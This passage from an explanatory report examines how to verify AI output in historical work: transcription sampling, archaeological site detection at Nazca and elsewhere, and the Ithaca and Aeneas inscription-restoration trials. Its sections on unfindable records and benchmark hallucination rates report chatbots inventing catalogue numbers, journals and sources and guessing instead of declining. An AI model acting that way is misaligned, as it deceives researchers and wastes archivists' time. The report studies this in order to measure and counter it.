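The true rate may be far below these limits, and an archivist who has checked 300 lines may have good reason to publish the transcription. But the sample does not show which of the other 999,700 lines are wrong, so the archivist cannot vouch for any particular one.

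The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker notices only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so at *d* = 0.5 the 300 clean lines are consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. For fluent errors *d* could be much lower, particularly if the checker reads the transcription first and checks the image only when something looks odd. A safer method is for the checker to transcribe the sampled lines without seeing the model's version and then compare the two by computer. This also removes most of the opportunity for automation bias.

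Sampling lines from a few pages weakens the result further, because errors cluster. If a checker takes 300 lines from ten pages and the typical failure ruins a whole page, the sample is effectively ten observations. Ten good pages are compatible with up to 26% of all pages being bad.

Qwen's figures on the Uruguayan archive show that this could matter in practice. Its mean error rate of 11.17% is roughly what one would get if 9% of pages failed completely and the rest had error rates of about 2%. A random sample of ten pages would then include no failed pages about 39% of the time.

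Software can find many of the ruined pages by flagging those with unusually little text or a lot of repetition. For subtler errors, a project could run two different systems and have a person read the lines where their transcriptions differ. Gardella and colleagues suspect that traditional and multimodal systems fail in different places, but say this needs more experiments. This check would miss any mistake that both systems make.

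Historians often rely on only a small number of lines, even from a huge transcription. Someone who finds and quotes 40 lines can check them all against the images in 20 minutes. This catches errors in the quotations but doesn't reveal lines the search missed. If the model has transcribed Pérez as Gómez, a search for Pérez will miss that line, and the historian has no reason to open the page. Counts based on the whole transcription can also contain unnoticed errors, since nobody checks the individual lines.

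### References to records that nobody can find

In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some of the world's most used research archives, warned in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions, and platforms. Vergano gives two examples in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*: the *Journal of International Relief* and the *International Humanitarian Digital Repository*.

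Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that ChatGPT now generates an estimated 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Some of these cite invented publications or manuscripts. Popular Science's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* applies the 15% to all of the library's reference questions, not just those sent by email. In both reports, the 15% includes all questions written by AI. Neither gives the share that cite invented sources, which must be smaller.

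Falls said that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn’t exist". With a good reference, one look in the catalogue or one request to the stacks will prove that a record exists. If nothing turns up, the archivist has to consider where else the record might be. The ICRC notice mentions incomplete citations and documents held by other institutions, and suggests looking into the reference's administrative history. An archive may also have renumbered its files, or catalogued a box without listing every sheet.

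Citations to published works are easier to check. A journal issue has a table of contents, so a librarian who finds the issue can quickly see if a cited article isn't there. Few archives have such a complete list of their letters and memoranda.

A short calculation shows how slowly failed searches add up. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone looks, that the record exists, and let *s* be the chance that a search would find it if it did. After one failed search, the chance that it exists anyway is:

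*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *q* × *s*)

Suppose a search finds 80% of the records that exist. If a careful scholar supplied the reference and *q*, the chance before searching that the record exists, is 0.9, there is still a 64% chance that it exists after one failed search. Four independent searches would have to fail to bring that chance below 5%. If a chatbot supplied the reference and *q* is 0.5, one failed search brings the chance down to 17%, and two bring it below 4%. In either case, one successful search is enough to show that the record exists.

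This is a good reason for the Library of Virginia's plan to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose when one came from AI. Staff can use that disclosure to decide how long to keep looking. The library also expects to limit the time it spends on verification. That is understandable, but some references that look invented will be real ones with a mistyped number, and the researchers who sent them may give up on records that exist. The ICRC already has to tell people that a missing record does not mean it is withholding information.

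A chatbot can attach a real catalogue number to a document it has invented, or cite a real letter for something the letter does not contain, so whoever checks the citation has to read the file as well as find the record.

### How often models guess

As of late 2026, some generative AI models decline to answer most of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, while others still guess more often than not. The ICRC notice warns that generative AI tools "always produce an answer" and cannot indicate that no information exists, a claim that is now too strong.

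The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions have short, exact answers, such as a date, a name or a number, and cover business, law, health, software, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The models have no search tools or documents. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that declining is better than being wrong. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

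The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. At maximum effort, it is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

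The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, the highest share in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% of them wrong. The missing figure for Claude Opus 5.5 can be calculated the same way.

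| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

The last column, which excludes partly correct answers, is closest to what a reader would experience. By that measure, Claude Fable 5.2 is more reliable than Claude Opus 5.5, even though it guesses slightly more often when it lacks the answer.

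These rates change quickly and sometimes get worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had brought OpenAI's rate down from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 59%. Rates can also vary with effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

These results don't measure how often chatbots invent archival references. A chatbot that can search an archive's catalogue may do much better than it scored without tools, and one whose user hasn't encouraged it to decline to answer may do worse. Every question in the benchmark also has a correct answer, whereas a researcher may ask for a letter that was never written. A model's broad knowledge doesn't help with such a request unless the model also declines to guess.

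## Archaeological sites detected in aerial images

An archaeologist who suspects that a mark in an aerial photograph is an ancient site can usually visit the place to check, which gives much better evidence than a second opinion on the photograph. But visits are slow, and software can flag thousands of places in a day, so most of these places get only a quick look on a screen. Visits to flagged places also reveal very little about the sites the software missed.

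### The Nazca survey

About 2,000 years ago, people in the Nazca desert of southern Peru cleared and piled stones to make pictures on the ground, called *geoglyphs*. The famous ones, such as the hummingbird, are line drawings that average about 90 metres across. Others, called relief-type figures, average about 9 metres and are now very faint. Archaeologists found an average of 1.5 figures a year from the 1940s to the early 2000s and 18.7 a year between 2004 and 2020, according to Archaeology's *Nazca Ghost Glyphs* (2025). That brought the total to around 430.

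Sakai, Sakurai and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to decide where to look for figurative geoglyphs at Nazca, and found 303 more in six months of fieldwork (*AI-accelerated Nazca survey nearly doubles the number of known figurative geoglyphs*).

Image-recognition networks usually learn from thousands of examples of each kind of object, but the team had only a few hundred geoglyphs. According to heise online's *AI-assisted survey discovers hundreds of new Nazca geoglyphs*, they started with a network already trained on photographs of other things, so it needed fewer examples of geoglyphs. They also broke each known figure into smaller pieces and used each piece as a training example.

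The team then ran the model on aerial photographs of about 650 square kilometres of desert. The model estimated the probability that each grid square contained a geoglyph. Archaeologists reviewed the 47,410 locations it picked out and kept 1,309 promising candidates, about one in 36. Between September 2022 and February 2023, they visited some of these on foot and photographed them with drones.

| Stage | Number |
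|---|---|
| Locations the model suggested | 47,410 |
| Candidates the archaeologists kept | 1,309 |
| Candidates visited | about 340 |
| New figures confirmed | 303 |
| – flagged individually by the model | 178 |
| – part of a group the model had flagged | 66 |
| – not flagged at all | 59 |

The New Scientist report *AI discovers hundreds of ancient Nazca drawings in Peruvian desert* gives the figures of 178 and 66, and Good News Network quotes CNN for the remaining 59. The number of visits is an estimate based on The Jerusalem Post's report that the team had studied 26% of the proposed areas, which is about 340 if the percentage refers to the 1,309 candidates. Sakai told New Scientist that nearly 1,000 still needed inspection, which is consistent with this estimate.

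Dividing 303 by 1,309 gives 23%, which is not the share of candidates that were real, because the team had not visited most of the other thousand or so candidates and 125 of the 303 figures were not individual suggestions by the model. Good News Network describes the fieldwork as narrowing 1,309 candidates down to 303, which wrongly suggests that the team had rejected the rest.

A better estimate of the success rate is 52% (178 of about 340), if each individually flagged figure corresponds to one visited candidate. The rate is probably lower for the unvisited candidates, because the team went to the more promising ones first. According to heise online, the researchers expect future fieldwork to find at least 248 more of the figures the model suggested. That would be about 26% of the remaining candidates, half the rate so far.

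The fieldwork was a good check, though it required some interpretation. A visitor can see whether someone has cleared or piled the stones, which may be unclear in an aerial photograph. It is harder to tell whether a worn patch of stones depicts a human head. Even in the drone images, some of the figures are difficult to recognise until someone draws the outline on them. The pottery that confirmed the mounds at Abu Ghraib was stronger evidence in this respect, because identifying it did not depend on recognising a picture.

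The model saved a lot of searching, but checking its suggestions was still slow. Popular Science's *Scientists use AI to help uncover elusive Nazca lines* reports that an archaeologist would need about 68 days of non-stop work to search photographs of the whole area for figures, compared with 78 hours with the AI. The team then spent more than 2,600 hours inspecting the highest-probability photographs and visiting places in the field, which is over eight hours for every figure confirmed.

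### Why most alarms are false

Most ground has no site on it, so a detector that is rarely wrong about empty ground can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a team cuts its aerial images into 100,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a site. The detector flags 80% of the tiles with a site and 1% of the tiles without one. It therefore finds 80 sites but also flags 999 empty tiles, so only about 7% of its 1,079 alarms are real.

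In general, if a share *r* of tiles contain a site, and the detector flags a share *s* of those tiles and a share *a* of the empty ones, the share of alarms that are real is:

*r*·*s* / (*r*·*s* + (1 − *r*)·*a*)

The table changes one number at a time.

| Case (100,000 tiles) | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sites, 80% detection, 1% false-alarm rate | 80 | 999 | 7% |
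| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 sites instead of 100 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 50,000 sites instead of 100 | 40,000 | 500 | 99% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate greatly raises the share of alarms that are correct, while finding every site barely changes it because false alarms still far outnumber real finds. The proportion of sites in the last row is unrealistic for a landscape but normal for a test, since researchers often score a detector on roughly equal numbers of images with and without sites. In such a test, 99% of a detector's alarms can be correct, compared with 7% for the same detector in the field.

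In the Abu Ghraib study, Pistola and colleagues tested their best network on 20 images, eight with a mound and twelve without. It found seven of the eight mounds and raised one false alarm, for an accuracy of 90%. One false alarm in twelve empty images is a rate of about 8%. At that rate, if only one tile in 1,000 had a mound, about 1% of the alarms would be real. Twelve images are too few to measure the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anything from under 1% to 38%. The team avoided most of the problem of false alarms by considering only places the network gave very high probabilities and having archaeologists choose among them.

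Using a stricter confidence threshold reduces false alarms but also means missing more real sites. For *Multiscale anthropogenic feature detection in the Argentinian Andes*, Peters, Jambajantsan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find stone enclosures, such as livestock pens, in satellite images. In test areas kept out of training, it found 56 of 73 enclosures and raised 73 false alarms at a 90% confidence threshold. At 95%, it raised 49 false alarms but found only 47 enclosures. Peters and colleagues chose the lower threshold because they wanted a list of places to check and could reject the false alarms later.

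Human screening can also remove false alarms, but it too loses some real sites. Suppose an archaeologist reviews the 1,079 alarms in the first example and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 72 sites and 50 false alarms, a much better list for a field team, but the archaeologist has discarded eight real sites. People may do worse in practice, since they tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

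At Nazca, the archaeologists set aside about 46,100 of the model's suggestions. Most were surely wrong, but if only one in a hundred had a figure, that would be about 461 figures, more than the whole survey confirmed. By the rule of three, to rule out a rate that high, archaeologists would have to visit more than 300 of the discarded locations, chosen at random, and find no figures at any of them.

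### Sites that nobody flagged

The 59 figures that the model had not flagged show that it misses some, but not how many. The model flagged 244 of the 303 figures, or 81%, but this is not its detection rate because the team did not search flagged and unflagged ground equally well. The team chose its destinations from the model's suggestions, so it probably found most of the 59 on the way or close by. It had little chance of finding a figure in a part of the desert with no promising candidates.

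Karsten Lambers, an archaeologist at Leiden University who was not involved in the survey, called it "a major step forward" but told New Scientist that the technology is more likely to find the more visible geoglyphs than the difficult ones. This is plausible because the model was trained on figures that people had already found, and people find the clear ones first.

A test on known sites will usually overstate how well a detector finds unknown ones, because the known sites tend to be easier to see. Suppose half of all sites are clear in aerial images and half are faint, and archaeologists have already found 80% of the clear ones and 20% of the faint ones. A model detects 90% of clear sites and 40% of faint ones. Four in five of the known sites are clear, so the model detects 80% of them in a test. Four in five of the undiscovered sites are faint, so it would detect only 50% of those.

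Missed figures can also affect what historians conclude from the finds. Sakai and colleagues report that relief-type figures lie on average 43 metres from ancient trails, and infer that individuals or small groups made them for people walking past. This inference is reasonable given the large number of figures, but the average would be too small if the archaeologists favoured candidates near trails when they screened the images, or mostly walked along trails. They would have to search ground far from the trails to rule this out.

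To estimate how many sites a detector misses, a team has to search a random sample of the ground that the detector did not flag. In the example with 100,000 tiles, the 98,921 unflagged tiles contain the 20 missed sites, or about one in every 4,900 tiles. A survey of 5,000 random unflagged tiles would find one site on average and have a 36% chance of finding none. If it found none, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 59 missed sites, so the detection rate could be as low as 58% instead of the actual 80%.

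This takes a lot of walking and gives only a vague answer, but the team can use its time better by sampling some kinds of ground more heavily than others. Suppose that 15 of the 20 missed sites are in the 10,000 unflagged tiles with the highest scores. A survey of a random 2,000 of those tiles would find about three sites, and each would count as five in the estimate because the survey covered one tile in five. The team would still have to survey some low-scoring tiles, because the faintest sites may well be there.

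Lidar has made this sort of test much cheaper in forests. A lidar scanner sends laser pulses down from an aircraft and times their return. Some pulses pass between the leaves, so researchers can build a model of the bare ground. *Over 20,000 precolonial earthworks in the Southwest Amazonia* (Pärssinen, Kalliola and colleagues, 2026) reports a lidar survey of western Brazil that looked for ditches and banks laid out in squares, circles and other shapes. The team flew six parallel lines, each about 445 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide, with 10 kilometres between lines. The evenly spaced lines covered about a tenth of the area, whether or not anyone had seen earthworks there.

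In the deforested parts of the area around the city of Rio Branco, the lidar showed 156 earthworks where the same team had previously found 30 in satellite images along the same survey lines. The satellite search had missed at least four in five. The satellite survey of coastal Peru missed about the same share, although the landscape, sites and method of checking were different. People had searched the images in both cases, so the low detection rate is not unique to AI. Visiting only the 30 known earthworks would have confirmed them without revealing the other 126.

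Some proposals for saving time would make omissions harder to notice. *Beyond the Greater Angkor Region* describes a model for detecting Angkorian-period reservoirs in satellite images. It finds about a quarter to a third of the reservoirs in an area, roughly the same share as students find, but with far fewer false alarms. The study suggests that an expert could save as much as 90% of the time by verifying the model's results and looking only briefly at the rest of the landscape.

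Having experts check the model's detections instead of searching every image could work fairly well at Angkor, because reservoirs cluster around temples and one correct detection leads the expert to its neighbours. Experts could easily miss an isolated reservoir, however. A good argument for this approach is that a full manual search would miss reservoirs too, because people's attention fades when they scan images for days or weeks. A team could find out which method misses more by having experts thoroughly search a few randomly chosen areas without seeing the model's results.

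### When the image is the only evidence

When the ground is inaccessible or the area is too big to check in person, specialists have to judge the detector's output from the same images it used, perhaps with the help of old maps or better photographs.

Casini, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *A human–AI collaboration workflow for archaeological sites detection*, built the network that the same group later retrained for Abu Ghraib. They began with 4,934 outlines of sites in southern Iraq, all confirmed by earlier ground surveys. A program compared the network's output with these outlines and measured an accuracy of 62.6%. After archaeologists reviewed the apparent mistakes, the accuracy rose to 80.4%.

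Most of the changes had a sensible reason. Many of the recorded sites are no longer visible in modern satellite images, and Casini and colleagues did not want to count missing them as errors. They reclassified these misses as correct rejections, which rose from 98 to 185. If the network missed a vanished site but outlined a visible one nearby, they counted that as a success. The share of sites detected rose from 65% to 79%.

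The higher figure better measures how well the network finds mounds that are visible today. The 65% figure is closer to the share of the region's sites that the network would find, since a mound that a farmer has levelled may still have archaeology under it. The adjustment is also biased, because Casini and colleagues describe a review of apparent mistakes, and reviewing only mistakes can hardly lower a score. To avoid this bias, the archaeologists would also have had to re-examine the apparent successes, ideally without knowing which were which.

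Casini and colleagues also tried the network on 104 square kilometres of Maysan province, which archaeologists had not surveyed on the ground. The archaeologists had used images to mark 20 "alleged" sites there. The network found 17 of the 20 and outlined about 20 more shapes, most of which the archaeologists considered useless.

Nobody had visited these places, so the 17 matches show only that the network's results were similar to the archaeologists' reading of the images. Some of the 20 alleged sites may be natural features, and some of the extra shapes may be real sites, as half of the network's extra suggestions at Abu Ghraib were.

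The fieldwork at Abu Ghraib also shows how well specialists can judge from images. Besides the network's eight suggestions, Pistola and colleagues visited 88 places and confirmed 77 of them, or 88%. They confirmed four of the network's eight, but the two rates aren't fairly comparable because the archaeologists had already identified the obvious mounds, and the network's count included only places they had passed over.

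A high success rate in one region may not carry over to another. When Casini and colleagues tested their network, without retraining it, on 215 well-preserved mounds in Uzbekistan, it identified only 25–30% of them. They suspect this was mainly because the landscape was greener and more built-up. They could measure the failure because they had a list of known sites. Without one, the network would have produced a map that looked just as reliable, and nobody would have noticed how many sites were missing.

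Only fieldwork could settle how many of the possible enclosures in the Andean study are real. The network flagged 572 in 1,750 square kilometres of rugged highland. Peters and colleagues reviewed them, mostly on screen, and removed 182, many of which were square rock outcrops or formations along riverbeds. They kept the other 390 (68%). In the test areas, however, only 43% of the network's detections were correct. At that rate, about 246 of the 572 would be real.

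There are innocent explanations. The test areas may have been harder than the rest, their labels may have left out some real enclosures, or the reviewers may have accepted too many alarms. The team surveyed a fraction of the whole area on foot, where it found 19 new features and confirmed several of the network's results. But Peters and colleagues say that this survey does not allow a direct numerical comparison.

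The reviewers also added 162 enclosures that the network had missed, for a total of 552. This puts the network's detection rate at roughly 71% (390 out of 552). The real rate is probably lower, because enclosures too faint for both the network and the reviewers aren't in the total.

Specialists can sometimes be confident from lidar that a site is real without visiting it. A square ditch several metres deep, with a bank around it and a straight road leading to it, has no likely natural explanation. Lidar is less helpful for showing that a place has no earthworks. In the Amazon survey, too little of the laser light reached the forest floor to show ordinary earthworks on 41.9% of the ground in the western part and 54.5% in the eastern part. Even large earthworks with deep ditches would have been invisible on 11.3% and 17.8%, respectively.

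Pärssinen and colleagues estimate that the whole region has 24,000–30,000 earthworks. They counted 347 along the six lines, so nearly all of the total is extrapolated. They divide the richer part of the region into seven blocks and assume that each has about 3,070 earthworks, the number they calculated for the Rio Branco block. The other six blocks, which the parallel lines did not cover, account for more than 18,000 of the total. Satellite images suggest that the number per block varies from about half the assumed average to two and a half times that average.

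It is also hard to tell an earthwork's age from its shape. The team assigns 235 of the earthworks along the lines to a civilisation it calls the Aquiry. Of these, 115 are four-sided or many-sided banks without ditches, a type that nobody had dated before. The team includes them because their shapes resemble those of the ditched enclosures, for which there are radiocarbon dates. The attribution is plausible, but excavating a few of the banks would provide a much better basis for it.

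### How registers should record unvisited candidates

Heritage authorities keep registers of known sites, which planners consult before approving a road or a quarry. If a register lists only "sites", later users may count an unvisited candidate in population estimates or put it on distribution maps as if it were confirmed. But leaving the candidate out means that builders may destroy it before anyone checks it. The register therefore needs a separate status for unvisited candidates, and another for places that someone has visited without finding anything.

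| Status | What it should mean | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw suggestion | The model flagged it and nobody has looked at the image | Keep in the project's files, outside the public register |
| Unvisited candidate | A named specialist has looked at the image and thinks it may be a site | Check before building; leave out of counts of known sites |
| Confirmed site | Someone has found evidence on the ground, or an image leaves no reasonable doubt | Count and map, with the type of evidence stated |
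| Visited, nothing found | Someone has searched the place without finding evidence | Keep the entry, with the date, the method and the condition of the ground |

Entries with the last status are kept rather than deleted, because ploughing or construction may have destroyed a site before the visitor arrived. Keeping them also saves the next team from repeating the trip when a newer model flags the same rock outcrop.

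Candidates vary a lot in quality, so the entry for each one should include the specialist's confidence in it. *Integrating remote datasets to identify precontact architecture and settlement patterns*, a survey of eastern Honduras from lidar and satellite images, records each remotely identified site at high, medium or low confidence. In one valley it lists five sites, one at high confidence and four at low. A planner should know which is which. Field teams should also visit some of the low-confidence candidates, because otherwise nobody will learn how often they turn out to be real sites.

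The entry should record the image and its date, the model and its score, whether the specialist saw the score before judging, and whether the site is visible in current images. Casini and colleagues had extra information for only about half of their sites, and notes on visibility for even fewer, so they could not easily tell the network's mistakes from sites that had disappeared.

Recording where people have searched is just as important. A blank area on a map of confirmed sites could mean that the area was empty, that trees hid the ground, or that nobody went there. If each survey's boundaries and method were recorded, later researchers could tell these cases apart and estimate how many sites are missing.

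Whether anyone has visited a candidate site also matters for training future models. Casini and colleagues propose that archaeologists review a network's predictions and add the good ones to its training data. This makes sense for sites confirmed on the ground. If the reviewers have only looked at images, any natural mound that both they and the network misidentified will enter the training data as a site, and the next network will flag more like it. If a register clearly marks unvisited candidates, the people who train models can leave them out.

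Some entries should not be public. Pärssinen and colleagues left earthworks in Indigenous territories off their maps and out of their database, which makes their results harder for outsiders to check. An authority in the same position could offer access on request to researchers who have the community's agreement.

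## Restoring damaged inscriptions: what the trials with historians measured

Epigraphers have no check equivalent to a site visit, so researchers test AI restorations by hiding known text and asking historians to restore it with and without a model's suggestions. Historians made far fewer errors with the suggestions in the two main trials, which tested Ithaca on Greek inscriptions and Aeneas on Latin ones. In the Ithaca trial, though, they could have achieved most of that improvement by always copying the model's first suggestion.

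### From a damaged text to a ranked list

Ithaca works from a typed transcription in which a dash marks each missing letter. It processes the text as both letters and words, because whole words carry more context but a damaged word may have only a few letters left. Assael and colleagues trained it to predict letters they had hidden, up to half of a text at a time.

To restore a gap, the network first estimates how likely each letter of the alphabet is at each missing position. The most likely letters taken separately may not form a word, so a procedure called *beam search* builds up whole restorations. It fills the positions in order of how certain the network's predictions are, starting with the most certain. It keeps many partial restorations as it goes, so that one bad early guess does not ruin the result. The historian sees the best 20, ranked by probability.

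Ithaca works best when the historian knows exactly how many letters are missing. Historians can often work this out on stone, because masons tended to space letters evenly, but not where the edge of the stone has broken away. Aeneas can also fill gaps of unknown length. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports a top-20 accuracy of 73% for gaps of up to ten letters and 58% when the length is unknown.

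Aeneas was trained on about 176,000 Latin inscriptions. It can use a photograph as well as the text, but only to predict which Roman province an inscription came from. It restores missing text from the transcription alone, so if the historian has misread a worn letter beside the gap, Aeneas cannot use a photograph to correct the mistake.

### What the historian can check

Both models produce *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the text that most affected a prediction. Assael and colleagues give an example from Delphi, where archaeologists have found more than 1,000 inscriptions recording the freeing of slaves. When Ithaca assigns one of these texts to Delphi, the map highlights words typical of such documents, including the word for "free".

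An epigrapher can see from this map that the model is relying on the document type. That is a reasonable clue, since so many of these texts come from Delphi, but it could produce a wrong attribution for a similar text from another city, so the epigrapher knows to look for other signs of origin, such as dialect or local names.

Saliency maps are less helpful for choosing between restorations. If "alliance" and "assembly" both suit the surrounding phrase, the maps may highlight the same words for each. The map for a wrong restoration may look just as sensible as the map for the right one, because it is evidence of how the model used the text, not of what the mason carved.

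Parallels are more useful for that purpose because they are real inscriptions that the historian can look up. Aeneas turns each inscription into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects its wording, date, place and relation to other texts, and then retrieves the inscriptions with the closest numbers. In one test, it matched a Latin altar with another from the same region, though it had been given no information linking the two, according to The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist*.

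The Debrief describes the parallels as the examples Aeneas used to generate its results. Google DeepMind's account suggests a looser connection, in which one specialised network proposes the missing letters and the parallels are found by comparing embeddings. A good parallel can therefore support a restoration, but it does not explain how the model arrived at that restoration.

The historian still has to open each parallel and check whether the relevant words survive on the stone or are an earlier editor's restoration, and whether the text is of the same kind and period. Since Aeneas retrieves similar texts, the historian should also search separately for inscriptions that have the rival wording. Ten decrees with "alliance" in the same phrase are weak support if another ten have "assembly".

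### The Ithaca trial

Two historians restored some of the texts in Ithaca's masked-text test, which had gaps of one to ten letters. They worked without Ithaca's help but could search the training inscriptions for parallels. The researchers also measured how well historians did when they could see Ithaca's top 20 suggestions. Pythia, in the table below, is an earlier model by some of the same researchers.

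| Method | Character error rate | Top-1 accuracy | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 59.6% | 25.3% | – |
| Pythia alone | 47.0% | 32.6% | 53.9% |
| Ithaca alone | 26.3% | 61.8% | 78.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's top 20 | 18.3% | 71.7% | – |

The test set had 7,811 inscriptions, of which the historians saw only a subset. Because short gaps are easier, Assael and colleagues calculated scores separately for each gap length and averaged the ten results. This prevents a different mix of gap lengths from distorting the comparison, but it would not correct for any other difference in difficulty between the historians' texts and the full test set.

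The historians were two graduate students with seven years of historical and linguistic training who specialised in Greek history and inscriptions. Assael and colleagues describe them as probably more capable than the average ancient historian but not yet equal to the few established specialists. They worked at a pace of 50 restorations in two hours, or 2.4 minutes per restoration. An editor preparing a publication can spend far longer on a difficult gap, and with more time even these two students would probably have scored higher than 25.3%.

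Assael and colleagues warn that the experiment is not a direct comparison between historians and machine learning, and that the two students do not represent all historians. But they write in the abstract that Ithaca improved historians' accuracy from 25% to 72%, "confirming the synergistic effect" of the tool. Later papers tend to repeat the figures without the warning. *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026), for example, credits Ithaca with raising "historians' restoration accuracy from 25 to 72 %".

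The small number of restorations makes some comparisons less reliable than others. If the students made 100 restorations with Ithaca's help, the margin of error on their 71.7% would be about 9 percentage points. If they made 50, it would be about 12. The improvement from 25.3% is far too large to be chance in either case. But the lead over Ithaca alone is only 9.9 points, barely more than the smaller margin and less than the larger one. The trial is therefore good evidence that Ithaca helped the students, but much weaker evidence that students using Ithaca do better than Ithaca alone.

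### How much choosing from a list explains

A historian who always copied Ithaca's first suggestion would score 61.8% without using any knowledge of Greek. Copying alone would account for 36.5 of the 46.4 percentage points by which the students improved, or nearly four-fifths. Their own judgement may have added the rest.

Choosing from a list is also easier than restoring a gap from nothing. There are about 190 million ways to fill six places with Greek letters, and although very few of them make sense, the historian has to think of the right one. Ithaca's list of 20 suggestions includes the right one in 78.3% of cases, and the historian then only has to recognise it. In the long Athenian decree *IG* II² 116, Ithaca's first choices included 45 mistakes, but each time the wording in the modern edition was in the top 20.

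Ithaca's first suggestion is right for about 62 of every 100 hidden passages. The right answer is further down its list of suggestions for about 16 and missing from the list for about 22. Historians who always picked the right answer when it was listed would score 78.3%. The students scored 71.7%, which is 60% of the way from Ithaca's score to that limit.

The trial's published results do not include how often the students accepted a wrong first suggestion from Ithaca, but the totals allow a rough estimate of *d* (the share of wrong suggestions that the students corrected) and *f* (the share of right suggestions that they replaced with wrong answers). The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that Ithaca was as accurate on the students' texts as on the whole test set.

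| What the students might have done | *d* | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every right first choice and found some of the answers further down the list | 26% | 0% |
| Found every answer further down the list but rejected some right first choices | 43% | 11% |
| As in the row above, and also restored 25% of the passages whose answer was not on the list | 58% | 20% |

All three rows give a final accuracy of 71.7%. The last row rests on the generous assumption that the students did as well on the passages Ithaca got wrong as on passages in general. Even under that assumption, 42% of Ithaca's wrong first choices would have ended in a wrong restoration, compared with 74% in the first row.

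Some of those errors would be wrong first choices that the students accepted, and in others they would have replaced one wrong answer with another. If historians accept wrong first choices too readily, a tool that shows the list in random order might help, but they need a better list or more parallels if they reject those choices and still cannot find the right answer.

When the students' restorations were wrong, on average about 65% of the letters were wrong with Ithaca's help and about 80% without it. These figures come from dividing the character error rate by the share of wrong answers. Errors this large would often put a different word in the text.

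### Better models and longer gaps

Other researchers have confirmed Ithaca's own score. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) ran Ithaca on 3,000 gaps from its original test set and measured a top-1 accuracy of 63.0%. Google DeepMind's updated Greek version, rebuilt on the Aeneas design, scored 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. For Greek restoration, the newer design's main advantages are therefore the parallels and the ability to handle gaps of unknown length.

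Cullhed and Thörn Cleland's own model, also called Stoicheia, scored 74.5% on the same gaps, higher than the students scored with Ithaca's help in 2022, though the scoring methods differ slightly. The correct restoration was among Stoicheia's top 20 suggestions for 81.7% of the gaps, so a historian who always chose correctly from that list when possible would gain only 7.2 percentage points over copying the first suggestion.

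This leaves a historian less room for error when checking suggestions. Rejecting 10% of Stoicheia's right first choices would lose about 7.5 points, more than the historian could gain from the rest of the list. With Ithaca, the historian would have to reject about 19% of the right first choices to cancel out the possible gain from the list on this test. A trial that found a benefit from human review of Ithaca's suggestions therefore may not apply to Ithaca's successors.

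All these scores are for gaps of up to ten letters, which make up 83% of the gaps in Ithaca's data. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) compared Ithaca with their own model for ancient Greek and found that longer gaps are much harder to restore. They tested both models on gaps of up to 20 letters in 1,482 inscriptions from another collection, excluding any that shared a run of 25 letters with Ithaca's data. With each gap length given equal weight, Ithaca's top-1 accuracy was 17.8% and its top-20 accuracy was 24.1%, compared with 24.8% and 39.3% for Apollo Restore.

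McGovern and colleagues argue that earlier tests inflated the scores because most of their gaps were very short. This criticism doesn't fully apply to Ithaca's published figures, which gave equal weight to every gap length from one to ten letters. But the ten-letter limit does make the task easier than much of an epigrapher's work. On gaps of up to 20 letters, the right answer would be missing from Ithaca's list about three times out of four, so choosing well from the list would be of little use.

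### The Aeneas trial

The Aeneas trial was larger and tested parallels as well as restorations. Google DeepMind invited 23 historians who regularly work with inscriptions. They ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit (Evans 2025, *AI for the ancient world*). The trial used 60 inscriptions from the test set. The historians first restored, placed and dated texts on their own, then worked with either Aeneas's parallels alone or both its parallels and its predictions.

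Working alone, the historians had a character error rate of 39% in restoration, according to ZME Science. With the parallels and predictions from Aeneas, their rate fell to 21%, lower than the rate for Aeneas alone. These rates are not directly comparable with those from the Ithaca trial, because the languages, texts and historians were different.

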